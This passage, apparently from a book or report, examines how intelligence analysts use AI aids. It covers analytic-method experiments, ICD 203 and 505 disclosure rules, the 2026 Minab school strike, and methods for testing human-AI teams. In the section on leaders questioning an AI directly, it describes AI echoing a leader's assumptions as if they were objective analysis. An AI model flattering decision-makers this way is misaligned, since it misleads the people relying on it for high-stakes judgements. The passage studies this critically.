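American and British handbooks recommend ACH, but few researchers have tested it properly. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the better tests, in which 50 British analysts worked on a problem with a calculable answer. Half had just taken a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. The others could work as they liked.

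The problem concerned a captured man from one of four invented tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the local population. The analysts knew how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which traits the man had. By Bayes' rule, the tribe with 30 per cent of the population had the highest probability of being his, 46 per cent.

In the ACH group, 36 per cent chose that tribe, as did 33 per cent of the others, while guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The ACH group paid more attention to how well each trait discriminated, but only 12 per cent of them used the base rates, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Anyone who used all 12 traits perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes would have wrongly picked the smallest one by a narrow margin. The depot case is just as hard for a method without base rates, since 38 of the depot's 40 past build-ups were exercises.

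The trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. The experiment therefore measures ACH as people use it after half a day of training. Strict use might not have been better, because counting only the evidence against a hypothesis ignores the evidence for it. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it scores worse than one with almost no support and one weak point against it.

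Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities the same analysts gave for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100 per cent. The average total was 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other. The ACH group's average error was also slightly larger, though both differences between the groups could be due to chance. ACH made people much better at judging which traits were useful, but the ACH users who were best at this were hardly any more accurate about the tribe.

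Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's four figures to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent, and averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it by 61 per cent. After the adjustment, individual analysts still had an average error of 15 percentage points, worse than the 13.5 points that someone who knew nothing would have had by giving each tribe 25 per cent. The average of all 50 had an error of only 9 points, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three people. The depot analyst could therefore ask two colleagues to write down their own probabilities before any discussion, which takes a few minutes.

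Other experiments also offer little support for ACH. Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the evidence more realistic by giving 227 Canadian graduates police cases with graded sources and reports that used words such as "likely". ACH did not make their judgements more consistent on any measure, and its users gave weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis. The cases had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. In a test of only 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without analytic experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced people showed less bias to begin with.

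None of this tests whether the method helps analysts notice a missing explanation, which may be its main benefit. Dhami and colleagues supplied all four hypotheses, and nearly everyone in both groups wrote them down. At the depot, the method would help if it led the analyst to add a third explanation to the two that the software presents. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but their problem had no missing explanation to notice. The depot analyst could sensibly draw the table, use it to find the evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, and ignore the totals.

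### Mapping the argument

A list of evidence also doesn't show how one claim depends on another. CISpaces, a prototype that British and American researchers built with help from professional analysts, displays a case as a map of claims, with links for support and conflict. The software finds sets of claims that are consistent with each other and presents each set as a hypothesis. It also records where each claim came from. In one example, an explosion at a pumping station could be due to gas or a bomb, and people nearby have fallen ill. When a check of the records suggests that one claim is out of date, the software recalculates, and the gas hypothesis no longer explains the illness.

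Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, asked six expert analysts from Britain and the United States to assess the tool. None had taken part in the earlier consultations about its design. They watched a ten-minute video, then answered 35 multiple-choice questions and 17 open ones. Most of the typical answers were favourable. The analysts thought the tool was relevant to their work and likely to make analysis more robust, and they liked being able to follow a colleague's reasoning. One valued the record of sources because a single piece of information often appears in several reports and looks like several pieces.

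The analysts' main complaint was time. One expected that writing out the claims and drawing the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold", and added that time "is the one thing that analysts don't have". Several thought the tool better suited to long-term questions, large teams or training.

Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the tool's methods may advance performance in intelligence analysis, but their evaluation provides little support for this. The six experts never used the tool, and nobody measured whether it led to better conclusions. In a statistical model of their answers, those who found the tool easier to use seemed to find it less useful, which Toniolo and colleagues attribute to the tiny sample. The evaluation is better evidence about what would stop analysts from adopting such a tool. Since 2022, language models have become able to draft a map like this in seconds,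 but the analyst still has to check every link.

### Looking for the deciding evidence

The table shows that the analyst needs to look for a return date for the tanks. This search takes more of the hour than any other step, and it is the one people are most likely to skip, because rating evidence already on the screen feels like progress.

The best evidence that machines can help here comes from medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into a game in which the player starts with a short description of the patient, must ask for every further fact, and pays for each test. Their system had one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor kept a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chose the tests that best separated them, and a third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis.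 The panel got about 80 per cent of the cases right, compared with 20 per cent for practising physicians, who had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines.

The underlying model, OpenAI's o3, was right 78.6 per cent of the time without the panel. The procedure's main benefit was therefore to reach the same answers with far fewer tests, which cut testing costs by about 70 per cent. An analyst with only an hour needs that kind of saving. The comparison does not show how much the challenger contributed, because all five roles worked together. Analysts also face a risk of deception that doctors reading blood tests do not, since the neighbouring army might plant a freight booking.

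A search can also miss a booking that exists. Suppose a quick search after the detector's flag would find an existing booking 60 per cent of the time. Using the same booking figures as before, finding nothing raises the probability of attack only from 33 to 41 per cent, so an empty search does not prove that the tanks are staying.

### Sources that fail differently

A shadow in a photograph that misleads one detector may also mislead a second, but it won't affect information from a railway official, an intercepted call about leave or a diplomat who drives past the depot. Any of these sources can be wrong too, but a ten-minute call to somebody with access to one of them is likely to be more useful than running another model.

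Asking a second language model is quicker than the phone call and so easily replaces it, but the second model may well share the first one's errors. Letting models discuss the question doesn't seem to help much either. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains that other researchers had credited to debates between models.

A different procedure is to assign the models opposite sides, so that they disagree by design. Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Participants judged factual claims about Covid-19 with help from either two AI systems arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 10 per cent overall compared with the single adviser. It helped people with mainstream views the most, but also moved some sceptics toward the right answer.

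The experiment used claims that were either true or false, so one of the two debaters was always defending the truth. In a debate about the depot between "exercise" and "attack", no one would argue for deception. The analyst would need to assign a debater to each explanation and remember that a model can write a good case for anything. If a model would argue just as persuasively for attack whether or not one was coming, the existence of its argument has a likelihood ratio of one. Only the facts in the argument can count as evidence, once the analyst has checked them.

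Analysts can also use a model to challenge their own work. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, set up a programme called REASON to build software that comments on analysts' draft reports, suggesting evidence they have overlooked and pointing out weak reasoning. Using a model this way may be safer than asking it for a verdict, since an analyst can open a suggested document and judge whether it is relevant.

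### Revising and recording why

After the search and the phone call, the analyst writes the new probabilities beside the original ones, with a sentence on why they changed, such as "attack 10% to 33% after the detector's flag; 33% to 5% after the freight booking". This shows which facts the judgement depends on, so if the booking turns out to have been planted, a colleague on the next shift can undo that one change.

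Writing down the reasons for a conclusion doesn't ensure that it follows from them, as shown by the nine analysts who contradicted their own tables. Checking that the probabilities add up to 100 percent takes seconds and catches at least one kind of error. It also helps if the software timestamps each entry, because reasons written after the assessment has gone out tend to justify it, and a reviewer couldn't otherwise tell when they were written.

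An analyst can check the revision itself by imagining how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which doing this made people less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. If the analyst would have accepted a finding of no launchers without question, distrusting the detector's flag now looks more like loyalty to the first judgement than doubt about the detector.

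### Interfaces that force a pause

People skip procedures when they are busy, so some designers build them into the software. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 people, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. One design required an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, one made people wait for it, and one showed it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations alone did.

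People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An agency that chooses software by asking analysts which they prefer may therefore reject the design that best reduces over-reliance. The designs also benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, though they presumably need the help less.

Analysts can also easily ignore a forced pause. A 30-second pause on each of 200 vehicle labels a night would take up an hour and 40 minutes, and analysts would soon spend that time on other things, such as email, instead of checking the labels. It makes more sense to require the pause only for the few outputs that could change what the minister does, such as the label for the activity as a whole.

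### Training in AI literacy

Analysts can hardly challenge a machine's answer without some idea of how the machine goes wrong. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that analysts need to be able to answer three sets of questions about these tools, though they don't need to learn to build or operate them. The first is what the tool can address and whether that matches what the decision-maker needs to know. The second is what data it learned from and whether the present case is similar. The third is what its output represents, such as a description, a prediction or a causal claim. At the depot, these questions would reveal that the classifier has two labels and was trained on other armies, and that its output describes how much an image resembles past preparations but does not measure intentions.

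Ellison also warns that analysts examine an output less carefully when it matches what they expected. The questions are good, but the essay reports no experiment, and analysts who know the questions may still not ask them on a night shift. The ACH course is a discouraging precedent, because most of its students dropped part of the method the same day.

Narrower training has worked better. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2015 study by Mandel in which analysts gave probabilities for two hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent consistently chose the one they had called more probable. After brief training with diagrams that turn probabilities into counts of cases, 83 per cent did. In another 2015 study, cited by Dhami and colleagues, a single session with a video game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. Both kinds of training gave people practice at one specific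 skill, and the game also gave personal feedback. A course for the depot analyst might therefore work best if it used real outputs from the depot model, including some of its mistakes, and showed analysts which mistakes they had missed.

### A standing duty to object

An analyst may have good reason to doubt the machine's label but say nothing if the supervisor likes it and three colleagues have accepted it. Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. A shared decision aid can make groupthink worse because, when everyone has seen the same label, their agreement looks like several independent judgements but may be only one.

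Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry into the Iraq war prompted Britain's Ministry of Defence to publish a handbook, *The Good Operation*, in 2018. It tells staff that everyone can challenge, and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". Many governments also use red teams, separate groups whose job is to attack a plan or an assessment. An organisation will ignore a red team that is too remote, but a team that is too close to the people it criticises will come to share their views.

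In an experiment Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published in 2001, groups produced more and better ideas when one member really held the minority view than when a member played devil's advocate. An appointed critic objects whether or not the answer is right, so colleagues learn to sit through the objections without considering them. A manager would do better to find the analyst whose recorded first judgement differed most from the machine's label and ask that person to speak first.

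Dissenters can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. The panel's report influenced later estimates, but the panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and it had fewer than half that number. Anyone required to challenge a machine's answer should therefore also have to name the evidence that would settle the matter, and the office should track the accuracy of both the challengers and the machine.

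### When there is no time

Analysts can fairly object that these procedures require time and expertise, which they lack. A newcomer won't learn from any table that this army books its wagons months ahead and often cancels them. A newcomer who fills in the table without knowing this may produce a wrong answer that looks rigorous. A tired expert with ten minutes might do better to trust experience.

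The objection is right about expertise, but procedures can show analysts where they lack it. A newcomer who can't say how likely a booking would be before an attack now knows what to ask a transport specialist.

The team can do much of the work before the last hour. In a quiet week, it can list the usual explanations for activity at the depot, find out which archive holds the railway records, and agree whom to phone. With only ten minutes left, the analyst can still record a judgement, identify the fact that would distinguish an attack from the alternatives, and make one call about it.

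The analyst can also ask which checks could change the minister's decision. A second flag would make no difference, but finding the freight booking would lower the estimated chance of attack to just below 5 per cent, the point at which moving the reserve brigade becomes worthwhile. The analyst should therefore spend the time looking for the booking. If no available check could lower the estimate that far, the analyst should send the warning now and continue checking afterwards.

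## Reporting the judgement to decision-makers

The depot analyst's hour is up. The search for a railway wagon booking found nothing, which leaves the probability of an attack at 41 per cent, and of an exercise or a deception at just under 30 per cent each. The minister will read a paragraph or two about this, probably after several other people have edited it.

### How doubt gets lost

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can then do little to check the conclusion and mostly has to trust the sender. No organisation can avoid this, since a minister can't look through 100,000 images a day. But it gives a lot of influence to the people who draw the conclusions.

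At the depot, detail is first lost when the detector turns a numerical score into a flag. With the error rates used earlier, the flag means there is about a 94 per cent chance that a launcher or a convincing dummy is present. The analyst writes "probable launcher or dummy". An editor who needs to save space shortens this to "launcher", and an official tells the minister that missiles have arrived for an attack. The editor could defend cutting "probable", because 94 per cent is close to certain. But "or dummy" was the only sign of the deception explanation, and without it the official had no reason to consider deception.

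When people leave uncertainty out of a report, an official can still recover it by phoning the editor, who can phone the analyst. But the analyst can't find out whether the detector's flag was a close call unless the software stores the confidence score. Even then, the score is useful only if the model is well calibrated for images like the one it flagged.

### What the American standard requires

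American agencies have written rules against some of this. Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) traces them to a 2004 law that drew on the inquiries into the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which analysts call ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies.)

ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether an adversary may have planted it. They should separate evidence from assumptions, and explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives, name signs that would change the judgement, and point out any change from earlier reports. They must not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, so listing possibilities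 without giving an opinion would break the rules.

For likelihood, analysts choose from a fixed set of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
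| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, which is separate from how likely the event is. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The terms make reports consistent, but they work badly in the depot case. At 41 per cent, attack is the most likely of the three explanations, yet the correct term for it is "unlikely". A minister who reads "an attack is unlikely" may not act, although moving the reserve brigade is worthwhile if the probability of attack is above 5 per cent. Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick, would call 41 per cent a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. The easiest remedy is to print the number next to the word.

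### Rules on disclosing AI

ICD 203 does not mention AI, but its requirement to describe methods presumably covers a detector. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to report on whether existing directives gave enough guidance on using, documenting and disclosing AI. In December 2024, ODNI set rules for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network.

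ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, contains the broadest rule on disclosure. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when the agency's AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings.

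The minister would learn from a watermark on the depot report that AI played some part, but not that the whole change in the judgement began with one flag. The rule is also hard to apply to things a machine left out. If triage software sent the freight booking to storage, it influenced the report a great deal, but the report has no sentence to label. And most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that staff lawfully use, unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else.

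Congress may add to these rules. *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2026) describes a bill that would write ICD 203 into law, order a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence, and require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting.

### Two versions of the depot report

Here is a version that hides the machine's role and the other explanations:

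> The neighbouring army is preparing to attack. Multiple sources show tanks, fuel trucks and missile launchers massing at the border depot, and military radio traffic has risen sharply. We have high confidence in this assessment.

And here is one that states them:

> We cannot yet tell whether the neighbouring army is preparing to attack (about 40 per cent), holding an exercise (about 30 per cent) or faking an attack (about 30 per cent). Yesterday we put the chance of an exercise at 80 per cent. Our estimate changed mainly because image-recognition software flagged a missile launcher. We have not confirmed this by eye, and it could be a dummy. We would expect to see the tanks, fuel trucks and radio traffic in all three cases. We have assumed that this army rarely takes launchers on exercise. If it takes them half the time, the chance of attack is about 20 per cent. Our confidence in these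 figures is low because they depend on one image and few past cases. A booking for wagons to take the tanks home would lower the chance of attack to about 5 per cent. We found none overnight, but could have missed one.

The first version opens by presenting one explanation as fact, while the second gives all three explanations with numbers and still identifies the most likely one.

"Multiple sources" is technically true, since the analyst has images and radio traffic, but only the detector's flag favours attack over exercise. A reader would assume that several sources had each pointed to an attack. The first version also turns one possible launcher into "launchers" and uses "massing", a word people use for armies about to invade. The second version states what the software contributed and that nobody has confirmed it.

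"High confidence" could mean that an attack is very likely or that the evidence is very good, and neither is true here. The second version states the likelihood of an attack separately from the quality of the evidence. It also states the most important assumption and how it affects the result, so an official who knows that this army always exercises with launchers can correct the figure. The minister can work out what to ask for next from the line about the wagons, and can see from the line about yesterday that the analyst has changed position.

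The second version leaves out the software's label for the activity as a whole, "attack preparation", because the analyst gave it no weight. It also omits the detector's error rates, which belong in an annex.

Both versions would persuade the minister to move the brigade, but the extra sentences matter for other decisions. The first version could justify evacuating the border towns or even striking first. If the army is bluffing to draw troops away from somewhere else, a minister who has read only the first version might strip another border of troops to supply the brigade.

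### What senior officials wanted to know

CETaS, the research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, studied how to write reports of this kind. Hughes and colleagues held interviews between June 2023 and January 2024. They also gave 16 senior officials an invented case about election security, with findings from a fictitious but technically plausible classifier.

The officials examined these findings much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, which helps to explain why they wanted support from other sources. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain it. They saw an AI finding as a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough on its own to justify serious action. At the depot, that would mean accepting the launcher as a lead while doubting "attack preparation", which seems about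 right.

The officials disagreed about how much technical detail they needed. A minority wanted to know how the model had been trained and tested, and how it had performed in the past. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide. People with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it and meant that the 16 reactions were not independent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may also have behaved differently because researchers were watching.

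Most interviewees thought a finished report rarely needed to say anything about AI beyond the fact that it had been used. The analyst is responsible for taking the model's limits into account, and one interviewee warned that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight. Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages. Analysts would start with information such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduce it to the model's accuracy and past consistency. They would then combine those two into one rating of "statistical confidence" to help them word the final judgement.

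This is deliberate uncertainty absorption, and one advantage is that everyone would do it the same way. But even if the detector were rated excellent, the minister would not learn from the rating that a flag can't distinguish an attack from a bluff.

Besides the accreditation programme mentioned earlier, Hughes and colleagues recommend:

- standard wording for AI's limitations, with guidance on when a report should mention AI at all
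- reports in layers, with a main text anyone can follow and technical information on request
- a review of what training analysts need
- basic training for decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings.

The briefings might have helped the official who felt unable to decide. But a busy minister will read only the top layer, so anything that could change the decision, such as the possibility of a dummy, has to be there and not in an annex.

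The official response published with the study is a foreword by the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ. They call the work "welcome" and "groundbreaking", and agree that questions about bias and reliability apply to AI as much as to traditional sources. They do not commit to any of the recommendations.

### The effect of speed

The first depot report takes a minute to write and ten seconds to read, so it has an advantage whenever people are in a hurry. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, addresses this problem in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay published in the CIA's journal in September 2026. Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward analysis that is quick to produce and easy to read, which over time makes it harder to sustain deep understanding or to hold back from a conclusion. An office may not notice this change, because nobody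 intends it and it rarely causes an immediate mistake.

The argument is plausible, though it doesn't rest on measurement. If the minister's office praises the analyst who reports first and never finds out who was right, other analysts will learn to report first. Edmondson proposes that analysts state their choice of "posture" explicitly. At the depot, an analyst might mark the overnight report as a quick first reading and say when a fuller one will follow.

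War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that analytic standards exist partly to counter the biases in quick, intuitive judgements, and that some army officers are therefore mistaken in thinking the standards unsuited to fast operations. ICD 203 also directs agencies to adapt how they apply its standards to the time available. An analyst with two minutes could still write, "Possibly an attack, possibly a bluff; depends on one unconfirmed software detection."

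### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the day the American and Israeli war on Iran began, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by the TV station KEYT. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The evidence that AI was to blame is much weaker than the evidence for other causes, though many people have since blamed it.

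There is strong evidence that the missile was American. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had reached this conclusion. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which was the intended target. People briefed on the investigation said officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. On the same day, sources told Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) that an error in the targeting information was probably the cause.

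All three reports relied on anonymous sources who were probably describing the same investigation, so their evidence overlaps, as it does when two detectors work from one image. The reports are good evidence of what the investigation had provisionally found, but they add less to the evidence that its findings were right.

Accounts of the warnings differ. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed a note by an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and that the military's computer systems did not share information with each other. Both accounts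 may be true, but they call for different remedies. Connecting the systems would help analysts see each other's notes, but it would not stop officials from dismissing alerts.

The claim that people relied too much on AI has the least public evidence behind it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November, describes press reports, citing American officials, that list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

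Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault, but the public evidence does not show that Maven or Claude selected the school. Even if the denial is true, AI could still be partly to blame. Software that works perfectly on an old database will produce an out-of-date target, and software that suggests targets quickly can leave people too little time to check them. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty people working around the clock would have nearly half an hour, enough to look at a recent image. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether speed was the problem without knowing how many people checked the targets, or how.

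Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "advanced AI tools" had helped pick targets and that humans had approved the strikes, according to the news summary site Particle News. The Patriot operators had also approved their targets. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that relying on human approval creates a false sense of security and that human control can even make things worse. For example, American navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely.

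The official findings on the Iran school strike could settle much of this. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Members of Congress demanded their release that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, Press TV (2026) attributed the phrase "cascade of preventable failures" to officials involved in the investigation, but the Iranian state owns Press TV. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November.

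If the reports about old data are correct, Minab is an extreme case of uncertainty absorption. A set of coordinates does not show who chose the place, what they thought it was or when anyone last checked. Under ICD 203, a report should describe the age of its information, and a date beside the coordinates might have prompted somebody to check. But if CNN's sources are right about the alerts, people had such a prompt and went ahead anyway.

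### Leaders who question an AI directly

A minister could bypass the editor and the official by questioning an AI system with access to the intelligence. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that policymakers are already starting to use intelligence this way, citing the CIA's OSIRIS platform as evidence. Another article there predicts that AI will bring leaders and intelligence providers closer together, and proposes replacing the finished report with a record of all the reasoning behind the assessment.

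Letting decision-makers question an AI directly would have several advantages. A minister could ask at midnight how many tanks were at the depot last October and get an answer in seconds. The minister could also ask what the word "launcher" was based on and learn that the object might be a dummy. Fewer people would handle the message, so fewer could remove its caveats. Analysts also sometimes protect their careers by telling leaders what they want to hear, and an AI would not have that motive.

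But the machine would still be absorbing uncertainty, and nobody would be checking how. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them as if they were objective analysis. The experiment with search agents described earlier gives this some support, because suggesting a wrong answer at the start made the agents much less accurate. A minister who asks "How soon could they attack?" has already suggested an answer. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* adds that fluent AI text makes it harder to judge whether its source understands the subject. That is a bigger problem for ministers than for analysts, who know the region and can spot an odd claim.

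Analysts can raise points that decision-makers haven't asked about. If a minister were asking about a military build-up, a good analyst would interrupt to say that it might be a bluff. An AI could do this if its developers designed it to, but ministers may not like a system that keeps challenging their questions, and could ask for a more agreeable one. It is also unclear who would be accountable if an AI gave a minister a wrong answer that no analyst had seen.

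It makes sense to let ministers ask the AI directly for facts, such as last October's tank count, when the answer comes with a source they can open. Questions about what the army intends should go through an analyst, even if the AI drafts the answer. The analyst should also be able to see what the minister has been asking. If every question overnight was about the range of the missiles, the minister has probably stopped considering that the army may be bluffing, and the analyst can raise that possibility in the morning.

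## Testing whether the team does better than either alone

The minister's report depended on a detector, an analyst and a procedure for combining what they found. The supplier may have tested the detector, and the analyst may have a good record, but neither fact shows how well the two work together. To find out, an agency has to compare the analyst alone, the detector alone, and both together on the same cases.

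Researchers often don't test the aid by itself. A team that does better than the analyst alone then looks like a success, even if the aid would have been more accurate without the analyst's changes. An agency may still want to keep a person in charge, for example so that somebody is accountable, but it should know how this affects accuracy.

### Setting up the test

An analyst who has already judged a case can't judge it afresh with the aid. One solution is to divide the cases into two sets, A and B. Half the analysts work through set A alone and set B with the aid, and the other half do the reverse. The aid also runs on every case by itself. Everyone should have the same sources and a realistic deadline, because a team with all day to check a label will do better than it would under normal time pressure.

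Only two of the depot's 40 past build-ups came before attacks, so 200 cases drawn at random from similar archives would include about ten attacks, too few to measure much. The test needs extra cases that preceded attacks. It also needs deceptions, preferably designed to fool the detector by people who know how it works.

Adding rare cases to a test can make the overall score differ from accuracy in real use. Suppose half the test cases are attacks and half are exercises. The team recognises 90 per cent of the attacks and 80 per cent of the exercises, while the aid alone recognises 75 and 95 per cent. Both score 85 per cent. Among 1,000 real build-ups, of which 50 come before attacks, the team would be right in 805 and the aid in 940. But the team would miss five attacks and the aid 12 or 13. If a missed attack does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the team's mistakes would do slightly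 less harm in total. The agency should report results separately for each kind of case, and decide beforehand how much each kind of mistake matters.

Undecidable cases have no single right answer, so testers can write them in pairs. The first version contains only the tanks, the fuel trucks and the radio traffic. The second adds a booking for wagons to take the tanks home. A good team keeps attack, exercise and deception open in the first version and sharply lowers the chance of attack in the second. A team that confidently names one explanation in both versions has settled on an answer too early, and one that gives all three equal weight in both is avoiding a judgement. Testers can also count how often each plausible explanation still has a probability of, say, 10 per cent or more. They should use the finished report for this count, since an editor may have deleted an explanation that the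 analyst kept.

### An example with 200 cases

Suppose an analyst working alone is right in 140 of 200 cases and the aid in 160:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Analyst wrong | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| **Total** | **160** | **40** | **200** |

The analyst now answers first, sees the aid's answer and may switch to it. Switching helps in the 48 cases where only the aid is right and does harm in the 28 where only the analyst is. If the analyst switches in a share *p* of the 48 and a share *q* of the 28, the number of right answers is

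140 + 48*p* − 28*q*

An analyst who switches half the time in both groups scores 150, which is better than working alone but worse than the aid. Switching 90 per cent of the time in both groups gives 158, still below the aid's 160. But an analyst who follows the aid in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 50 per cent of those where it is wrong scores about 169.

When *p* and *q* are equal, the formula becomes 140 + 20*p*, which is at most 160. So an analyst who can't tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice can at best match the aid, by always following it. With perfect discrimination, the team would score 188. Under this formula, the team always gets the remaining 12 cases wrong because the analyst can only choose between the two answers.

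A real advantage can be hard to detect even with 200 cases. The team that scores 169 corrects the aid in 14 cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in about five. If each of those 19 changes had been as likely to hurt as to help, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The agency would need more cases and several analysts before it could conclude much.

The gain also takes time. If the analyst spends ten minutes on each case, the nine extra right answers take 33 hours, or more than three and a half hours each. That is a good use of time if one of the nine cases is an attack, but probably not if they are all mislabelled lorries.

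### Reliance, doubt and accuracy

Agencies can't replace this test by asking analysts whether they trust the aid. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and distinguished trust (an attitude) from reliance (what people do with advice), and both from appropriate reliance. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they offer little guidance on how experienced analysts would behave.

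One common measure of reliance is the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. In 76 of the 200 cases, either the analyst or the aid is right, but not both. An analyst who switches in 38 of those 76 has a switch fraction of 50 per cent. If all 38 switches are corrections, the team scores 178. If 28 are mistakes and 10 are corrections, it scores 122. The agency therefore needs *p* and *q* separately, and can get them only if the software records the analyst's answer before displaying the aid's.

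For probabilities, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the aid's figure, as a share of the distance between that figure and their first estimate. An analyst who starts at a 10 per cent chance of attack, sees the aid's figure of 90 per cent and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. This too measures only how far the person moved, so testers also have to check whether the move made the estimate more accurate.

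Greater confidence can also be mistaken for success. Suppose an analyst judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and always gives the chosen answer a 70 per cent chance without the aid and a 95 per cent chance with it. In the table, entropy measures expressed doubt and the Brier score used earlier measures accuracy. Lower Brier scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

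| | Stated probability | Right answers | Expressed doubt (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 70% | 70 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| With the aid, no more accurate | 95% | 70 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| With the aid, more accurate | 95% | 95 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Doubt falls by the same amount in both rows with the aid. But if the analyst is still right only 70 times, the score is worse than before, and worse than always saying 50 per cent. The analyst would need about 77 right answers at the new level of confidence to score as well as without the aid. A manager who sees reports become firmer after buying an aid can't tell from this which row applies.

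### Do teams outperform their members?

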